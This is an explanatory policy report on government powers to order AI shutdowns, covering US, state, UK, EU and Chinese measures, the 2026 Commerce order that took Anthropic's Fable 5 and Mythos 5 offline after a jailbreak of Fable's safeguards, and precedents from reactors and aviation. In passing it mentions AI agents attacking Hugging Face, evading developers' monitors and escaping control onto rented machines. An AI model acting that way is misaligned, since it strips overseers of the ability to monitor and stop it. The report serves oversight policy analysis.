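CISA could subpoena documents and testimony, and could investigate outside the United States where other laws allow it. Freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the non-public material that companies submit. This would protect trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it would also mean that the public learned about an order mainly from the notices to users and whatever Congress chose to release.

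### Will the House bill pass?

In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the bill lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

They would do so from a better position, since Democrats won control of both chambers in the election and House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, on 18 November. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) reports that President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, and describes AI as one of the few areas of policy with support in both parties. Moran's sponsorship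 is one sign of that support, but a single Republican co-sponsor is weak evidence that two-thirds of each chamber would vote to override a veto.

### Would other bills leave the decision to the company?

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it, and the bill would not let the government order a shutdown.

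On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Senate therefore did not vote on the bill's merits, and Kennedy can still pursue it through ordinary procedure.

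Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He worried that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that analyzes prescriptions. That is a fair question about any bill that relies on the word "advanced", and the House bill's thresholds help answer it. The House bill would cover a prescription program only if it used a model that cost more than $100 million to develop and its operator earned at least $500 million a year from it. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, saying that another study could cause further delay.

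Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same title on 24 September. It would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Feldgoise and colleagues' list of recent kill-switch proposals includes Kean's, Lieu's and a link to a Senate bill, S. 5417, which is probably Kennedy's.

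These bills would be easier for companies to accept than Lieu's. They would deal with a developer that had never built a working switch, but not with one that had a switch and wouldn't use it. If the government disagreed with a company about the danger, it would still have to look for some other law to use, as it did in June.

Two other proposals would have officials intervene before a system is in use. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee. Developers would have to submit information about advanced systems to a new Department of Energy program and could not deploy a system until it met the program's criteria, PYMNTS reports. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently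 and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

A check before release would avoid the disruption of withdrawing a model that millions of people rely on. But such a check, like the testing Amodei proposes, is poorly suited to a sudden emergency, so a government that adopted it might still want a shutdown power.

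Senators from both parties expected none of these bills to move soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, cites an Associated Press survey of Congress in which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." That was two months after the Hugging Face incident, which evidently had not prompted Congress to act.

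### What did Anthropic propose?

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Outside evaluators who test models would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

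Lieu's bill lets the Secretary act first, and a court may review the decision later. Anthropic's draft requires a court decision before the government acts. Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary must find that an incident has already happened, though it could be as limited as a model hiding something from a monitor. Anthropic's draft requires no past incident, but the danger must be both catastrophic and imminent.

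Each proposal would therefore cover cases that the other would miss. Suppose a test showed that a model on sale could help users cause a mass poisoning, and intelligence suggested that a group was about to try. Anthropic's draft might allow a court to block the model, but Lieu's bill would not allow an order until something had happened. Now suppose that agents had been evading their developer's monitors for a week without doing any visible harm. The Secretary could act under Lieu's bill, but a judge applying Anthropic's standard would probably refuse an order because no catastrophe was imminent.

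Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. After the criticism, the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

### What could the states do?

When California Governor Gavin Newsom named the advisers for his September executive order, the ideas under consideration included requiring companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most powerful models. His office's announcement did not mention giving officials the power to order its use.

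The Governor of California appointed four advisers. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University studies how to design legal systems for AI, and Rob Reich of Stanford University formerly advised the US AI Safety Institute. Alondra Nelson once ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Jason Goldman was the first White House chief digital officer. Most of their published remarks concerned independent verification, and only Goldman raised the question of "whether a model can be reliably shut down."

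In November, Newsom released expanded recommendations that would let state officials order an immediate shutdown, Lost Coast Outpost reported. That goes further than SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024. The recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to act on them. Newsom has already signed SB 813, a separate law by state senator Jerry McNerney that sets up a framework for independent oversight.

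Several leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, so a California official might be able to stop a model that people use in every other state and abroad. That makes the power more effective than one held by a state with no AI companies, but it also gives people elsewhere reason to object that they never voted for the official.

Congress might limit states' power to regulate AI developers. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would prevent states from adding substantive new requirements for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast traces the bill to a June draft that would have overridden state rules for three years. Shutdown orders are not among the bill's three subjects, so a state kill switch might survive, but a company could argue that the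 bill blocks states from requiring the audits and incident reports needed to support one.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. The new bill text had not appeared by late November. Lieu accepts that federal law can displace state law, but told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards. If Congress passed minimum federal standards together with a federal shutdown power, a developer might have to answer to both the federal government and California. No proposal yet covers what the developer should do if one ordered a shutdown while the other wanted the system kept running for a hospital.

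### Why did Britain reject a kill switch?

Alex Sobel's amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister have a data centre shut down. It dates from May 2026, before Lieu's bill.

In September, the government objected that the same model would remain available elsewhere. Hale (2026) reports the decision in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The title is a quotation that makes the point more bluntly, and it refers to superintelligences from the United States.

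The argument has some force in Britain, where many of the models people use come from American companies and can run on servers abroad. In such a case, a minister using the powers in Sobel's amendment would have nobody to order. The argument is much weaker in the United States, because an American order would go to the companies that build many of the world's leading models. A country's need for outside help therefore depends largely on where its AI comes from, and most countries are in Britain's position.

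The headline's argument is about superintelligence, but a shutdown power could also be used against less capable systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent. Such a power might limit the harm from smaller incidents in Britain even if it could not prevent the worst disaster. The amendment has little chance of passing against the government's wishes.

### What can the European Union and China already do?

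The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. This is a capability duty, because the provider builds the control and the deployer's staff use it. A personal agent such as Muse would not count as high-risk unless someone used it for one of the purposes the Act lists.

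This requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Officials have separate powers to take systems off the market. If a national authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawing a system stops further supply but may leave existing copies in use. A recall can include disabling copies that customers already have, so it comes closer to a kill switch. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. It could presumably choose a much shorter one, but it would first have to evaluate the system, and a population of agents could do a lot of harm in the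 meantime.

For general-purpose models, which underlie most agents, the Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Fines under the House bill, at $20 million a day, would take 75 days to reach the same amount, treating a euro as a dollar. The European fine is therefore the larger threat to a big company that defies an order for a week, which is probably the period that matters.

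China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, apply to agents that are part of a generative AI service offered to the public in China. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. Providers must also stop generating and transmitting illegal content when they discover it, and must restrict, suspend or end service to customers who use it for illegal activities.

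This is a shutdown order in the sense used here, although the government designed it largely to control what a service produces, and less to deal with agents that escape their operators. The measures also exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an internal test like OpenAI's, and Lieu's bill might not either.

The table compares the main powers and proposals as they stood in early December 2026. If a text has no review procedure of its own, the table lists the one available under general law.

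| Measure | Who decides | Who carries it out | Review available | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Kill Switch Act* (US) | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company offering the system | Petition to the Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | The developer | The developer | None needed, as officials give no order | Fast-track attempt failed in the Senate; Kean has a House bill of the same title |
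| Anthropic's draft (US) | A court, at the government's request | The developer | Appeal to a higher court | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised to revise it |
| California recommendations | State officials | The developer | Depends on the eventual law | Not yet law |
| Sobel's amendment (UK) | A minister | The data-centre operator, or the minister if it refuses | Judicial review | Opposed by the government |
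| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The deployer's staff for the stop button; national authorities for a recall | The deployer for the stop button; the company responsible for a recall | National courts, for official orders | Stop-button duty due in August 2026; Commission proposed a delay |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | The model's provider | Court of Justice of the European Union | Enforcement powers due from August 2026 |
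| China's generative AI measures | Regulators | The service provider | Administrative appeal or lawsuit | In effect since August 2023 |

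## What happened when the US government forced two models offline?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The United States had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. The case is the closest real example of the shutdown orders that Congress is now debating.

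Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a few vetted organizations for defensive work, in a program named Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June with stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a method of getting past such safeguards.

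### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, tested Fable in the week of its release, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the government heard of it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

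Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. That spring they had approved 111 organizations, many of them abroad, for access to an earlier version. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

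The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," and offered no details. Anthropic left them running. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

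The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before sending the models to any other country or giving them to any foreign person "wherever located", and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but Anthropic says he gave no specifics.

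Under the order's terms, Americans could have kept using both models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable gone for everyone and knew the order would have this effect. Both sides' accounts of the earlier talks support that reading, since the government first demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model altogether.

### Why it took only an evening

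The shutdown came less than five hours after the letter and about a day after Jassy's call. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, so a large user base evidently doesn't make a model slow to stop.

The legal order also made a difference. Anthropic turned down an informal demand in the afternoon and obeyed a binding one that night, while saying publicly that it thought the government was wrong. A developer that disagrees about the danger may still comply when an order is legally binding. But Anthropic had strong reasons to comply. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a fight with the Commerce Department over criminal penalties would have frightened investors.

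This shutdown involved almost none of the problems that make shutdowns hard. Officials knew which models they wanted stopped and which company to call. Anthropic had not published the weights, so nobody else could lawfully run a copy without its agreement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable through their cloud services, but they cut off access too, and Anthropic later had to arrange with them to restore it. The case is therefore no evidence that anyone could stop agents that had escaped their developer's control, hidden on rented machines or taken over the developer's systems.

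The shutdown was only a partial test of stopping agents, even ones that are under control. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so a customer whose agent ran on Fable could presumably connect it to an older Claude model and carry on. That was acceptable when the concern was what one model could do. If the agents themselves had been misbehaving, officials would have needed an order that also prevented them from being switched to other models.

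### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had earlier led the White House's AI policy, gave the fullest version of the government's case the day after the shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account, which he based on conversations with people inside and outside the government. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable from the full powers of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and that a company known for its warnings about Mythos had put its product ahead of safety.

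Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that demonstration.

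If those results are right, the order kept almost nothing from attackers, who could have got the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic chose and ran the tests, and it had a lot of money at stake. Two outside specialists broadly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. She was not wholly independent, since Anthropic had given her the report and brought her in to assess it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

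The government says it did its own analysis. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked who did the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. CAISI may well have the expertise, but it belongs to the department that issued the order. No body independent of both the government and Anthropic is known to have tested the evidence beforehand.

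CAISI's own view of the safeguards is hard to establish. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the later improvements, and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. That seems inconsistent with an emergency order, but strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap, and this account of CAISI's opinion is Anthropic's.

A jailbreak of Fable also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to approved partners. Fear about who those partners were would explain it better. According to Tom's Hardware, the news outlet Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. The two sides may have been arguing about different dangers,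 and if so, evidence about the jailbreak would not have settled the dispute.

They also seem to have had different standards. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts told Herrera and Nolan that every current AI model can be jailbroken in some way, and Anthropic had said so when it released Fable. Under the officials' standard, the government could have withdrawn any model on the market. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That distinction is sensible if the jailbreak really unlocked Mythos's abilities, which was the main point in dispute.

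### Is using a model an export?

The government acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which control the sale abroad of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A new control normally goes through a public process in which companies can comment. With an "is informed" letter, the bureau skips that process and privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once.

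Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Kessler told Congress that the letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that a license application gets. Skipping that review makes the letters faster to issue, but it also removes the people most likely to notice a mistake.

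Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters via the Miami Herald, 2026). The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, which is an odd basis for an order that also covered civilians in countries such as Canada.

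The order reached people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. A British engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore needed a license to work on the company's own model. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order and before its text became public, points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault.

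The law is unsettled on whether someone who only uses a model has received any technology. When a person in Paris sends Fable a question, the weights stay on the servers and only an answer comes back. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

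The government's best reply is that access might give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. The bureau has written that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

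Rozenshtein offers another theory, that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make something the regulations already cover, such as tools for cyberattacks. This would fit an answer explaining how to break into a power company much better than one giving travel advice. The lawfulness of a blanket ban would then depend on how well Anthropic's safeguards separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which is part of the factual dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

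Rozenshtein judged the order at least legally plausible. After the text leaked, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground." The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to rule quickly, and whether the order was legal apparently remains undecided.

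On 18 June, four House members wrote to Lutnick to ask what tests supported the order, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had followed the consultation process in the 2018 act, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). One of the four was Ted Lieu, whose own *AI Kill Switch Act* might not have allowed the order, because its exclusion for structured testing could cover Amazon's discovery of the jailbreak.

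### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by the Sunday, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. The first relief came on 26 June, when Lutnick let approved US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline longer, presumably because officials could check a list of named users but not a worldwide public.

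For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. As a result, Fable now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those instead. The classifier deals with one jailbreak and doesn't make Fable impossible to bypass, so the government either dropped that demand or had never insisted on it as firmly as the press reported.

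Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to supply computing power for government tests. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
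- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

An agreed scale might have shortened the June dispute, which was largely about the first criterion. Someone both sides trust would still have to do the scoring.

Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick announced the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Alignment with US interests is a vague test for other developers to follow. In his 26 June letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved users "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

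The action affected other companies within weeks. OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary arrangement in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before its release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. The arrangement is still legally voluntary, but a developer that saw what happened to Fable might feel obliged to take part.

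### Customers and defenders

Most customers had used Fable for three days at most and could go back to another Claude model, so the shutdown was probably just a nuisance for many of them. But Legion, which has employees in Canada, said that each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion has reason to describe its losses in strong terms because it is suing the government, and it is surprising that a business could come to depend on a product so quickly. A sudden ban on a model that companies had built into their work over a year would do far more damage.

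Security teams complained loudest. Stamos organized an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. They argued that the order took the best tools away from the people who fix software without hindering attackers, and called it a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

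According to SecurityWeek, the letter also said that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. This weakens the argument that losing them hurt defenders. If other models are nearly as good, neither attackers nor defenders lost much on 12 June. If Mythos is far better than the rest, its loss hurt defenders badly, but the government also had more reason to worry about a jailbreak. The signers could answer that even a modest advantage matters when a team has thousands of flaws to fix. Public accounts of the episode don't give figures for the repairs it delayed or the attacks it prevented, so it is hard to tell which effect was larger.

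Some of them also feared a slower effect. If developers think the government will punish a model for finding vulnerabilities, they may remove abilities that defenders use every day. The extra refusals from Fable's new classifier are a small example.

### A switch in Washington

Anthropic had already blocked its products in China, so the order mostly cut off Americans and users in friendly countries. Several allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to the Just Security essay on the shutdown. They also waited longer than Americans to regain access. The approvals of 26 June covered US organizations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign Glasswing partners.

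Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, wrote in response that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight." The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory," according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Their argument doesn't depend on whether the United States was right about the jailbreak. A hospital in Lyon that uses a hosted American model can't keep a copy, gets no notice of an order and has no one in Washington to appeal to. The US government evidently understands the problem. In a memorandum a week before the shutdown, the president told national security agencies to make sure that no company could, without the government's approval, disable AI that American forces depend on. Just Security notes that the government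 then made Anthropic disable AI that America's allies depended on.

Competitors used the shutdown to promote their own models. The day after it, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that customers anywhere could download it and run it themselves. A Japanese developer, Sakana, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser, in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026), treat these releases as responses to the order. In Z.ai's case, only the advertising could have been a response, because training a model takes longer than a day.

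The shift toward Chinese models had also begun much earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Low prices probably explain much of the growth. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may not resemble a ministry choosing a supplier for ten years, which is the kind of customer most likely to consider the June shutdown when choosing.

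Such a ministry could avoid a sudden cutoff by downloading a model, but it would still need foreign chips and, before long, a newer model. If someone later found a dangerous fault in the model, the ministry would have to deal with it alone, because nobody abroad could withdraw its copy.

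## What do other safety-critical technologies show?

Governments can already order that reactors be shut down, airliners grounded and driverless cars taken off the road. Supporters of a similar power over AI can cite these precedents, as Amodei cites the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) regulation of aircraft. But the industries differ in who stops the activity, how they stop it, what evidence they need and how the activity restarts. In most of them, the official who gives the order cannot directly switch off the technology.

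### Nuclear reactors

Operators stop a nuclear reactor by driving control rods into its core. The rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, which ends within seconds. An automatic protection system does the same when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit. Both controls belong to the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, keeps inspectors at working plants, but federal rules let only licensed operators work the controls.

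The NRC regulates a reactor through its operator's license, which it can modify, suspend or revoke under the eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*. Normally the company has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing. The order can take effect at once if public health or safety requires it, or if the company broke the rules willfully.

The company can then ask a presiding officer to lift the immediate effect, arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error." It must offer some evidence for this, but the NRC's staff have to persuade the officer that the order was justified. The NRC (2015) amended the rule to clarify this division of the burden. The staff must respond within five days. The officer cannot pause the order while the request is pending. Even if the company wins, the order remains in force until the NRC's commissioners have considered the officer's decision.

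This is hard on the company, but it is fairer than the first stage of review in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, in which the Secretary of Homeland Security would reconsider the Secretary's own order. The NRC's rule sets a standard of evidence, and someone other than the staff defending the order applies it. The rule also allows other people who may be harmed by an order to request a hearing, which the bill does not.

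An NRC order with immediate effect can change a plant's license without closing the plant. *EA-05-190*, for example, changed the licenses of two reactors at Indian Point, near New York City. But in March 1987, the agency shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. Its automatic systems couldn't detect this problem, and the staff were unlikely to report themselves, so the case shows what an outside authority can add to an operator's own controls.

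Stopping the chain reaction isn't enough to make a nuclear reactor safe. Just after shutdown, the core still produces about 6 or 7% of its full heat, and pumps have to carry that heat away. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami cut off the power for cooling and three cores melted. Similarly, whatever an AI agent was managing may still need attention after the agent is shut down, so a shutdown order should name who will provide it.

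The United States has fewer than 100 nuclear power reactors. Each is in a known place, nobody can copy one overnight, and each needed a license before it started operating. Officials therefore know where to send an order and can suspend a reactor's license. AI developers in the United States need no such license, so the government has to base an order to them on some other legal authority, such as the export law it used in June.

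### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Another MAX, flown by Lion Air, had crashed off Indonesia the previous October, killing 189. On 13 March the FAA grounded the plane in the United States.

The FAA cannot stop an aircraft remotely, and it didn't need to in order to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) prohibited US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in US territory, and the airlines then parked their planes.

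Most other large aviation authorities had acted sooner. China and Indonesia grounded the MAX on 11 March, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union banned it the next day. More than 40 countries had banned it before the United States did, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. Canada acted only hours before the United States, Miller and Gillies (2019) reported for the Associated Press.

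The day before the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, its acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, announced that the agency had no basis to do so, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). President Trump then called for a grounding, and the FAA ordered one. Boeing recommended suspending the global fleet of 371 aircraft, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. airlines, Boeing ground all 737 MAX aircraft after FAA reversal*.

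The FAA did have new evidence. Investigators had learned from the wreckage how the Ethiopian plane was configured just after takeoff, and better satellite data showed its flight path. Both suggested similarities to the Lion Air crash. The agency said only that the two crashes might share a cause and that this needed investigation. Because the evidence and the president's demand arrived on the same day, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

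The FAA's more serious delay came earlier. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before it was ready. The FAA had clear legal power to ground the plane but used it too late. A regulator that fears blame may make the opposite mistake and stop things too readily, as in the earlier example.

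The order dealt with the safe-state problem in one sentence. Planes already in the air could complete "their soonest planned landing" but could not take off again. Airlines could also get permits to fly planes without passengers to a storage or repair base. An order to stop AI agents could make similar exceptions, such as letting an agent finish a bank transfer it had begun but not start another.

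An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate, and with it the right to fly any plane. That would deter a large company more than the daily fine in the House bill. Anyone with a substantial interest in the grounding, not just the airlines, had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. Like an order under the House bill, the grounding had no expiry date.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months. The FAA reviewed the plane's automated flight control system and, on 18 November 2020, signed an order clearing the way for its return. Airlines first had to install new software, separate some of the wiring, test the sensors that had given the old software false readings, retrain pilots and fly each plane without passengers. Authorities in other countries decided separately when the plane was safe to fly.

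| Authority | Stopped MAX flights | Cleared the MAX to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| Britain and the European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

Each aviation authority could enforce its own decision on the Boeing 737 MAX, because an airliner has to enter a country's airspace to carry passengers there. Britain's ban worked without American help. The British government objected to an AI kill switch because people could still reach the same system from abroad, but that objection doesn't apply to the MAX. Aircraft are also registered individually, and a grounded plane can't be copied the way software can.

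### Driverless taxis

A fleet of robotaxis is more like a population of AI agents, since many copies of one company's software operate at once. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi stopped on top of her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

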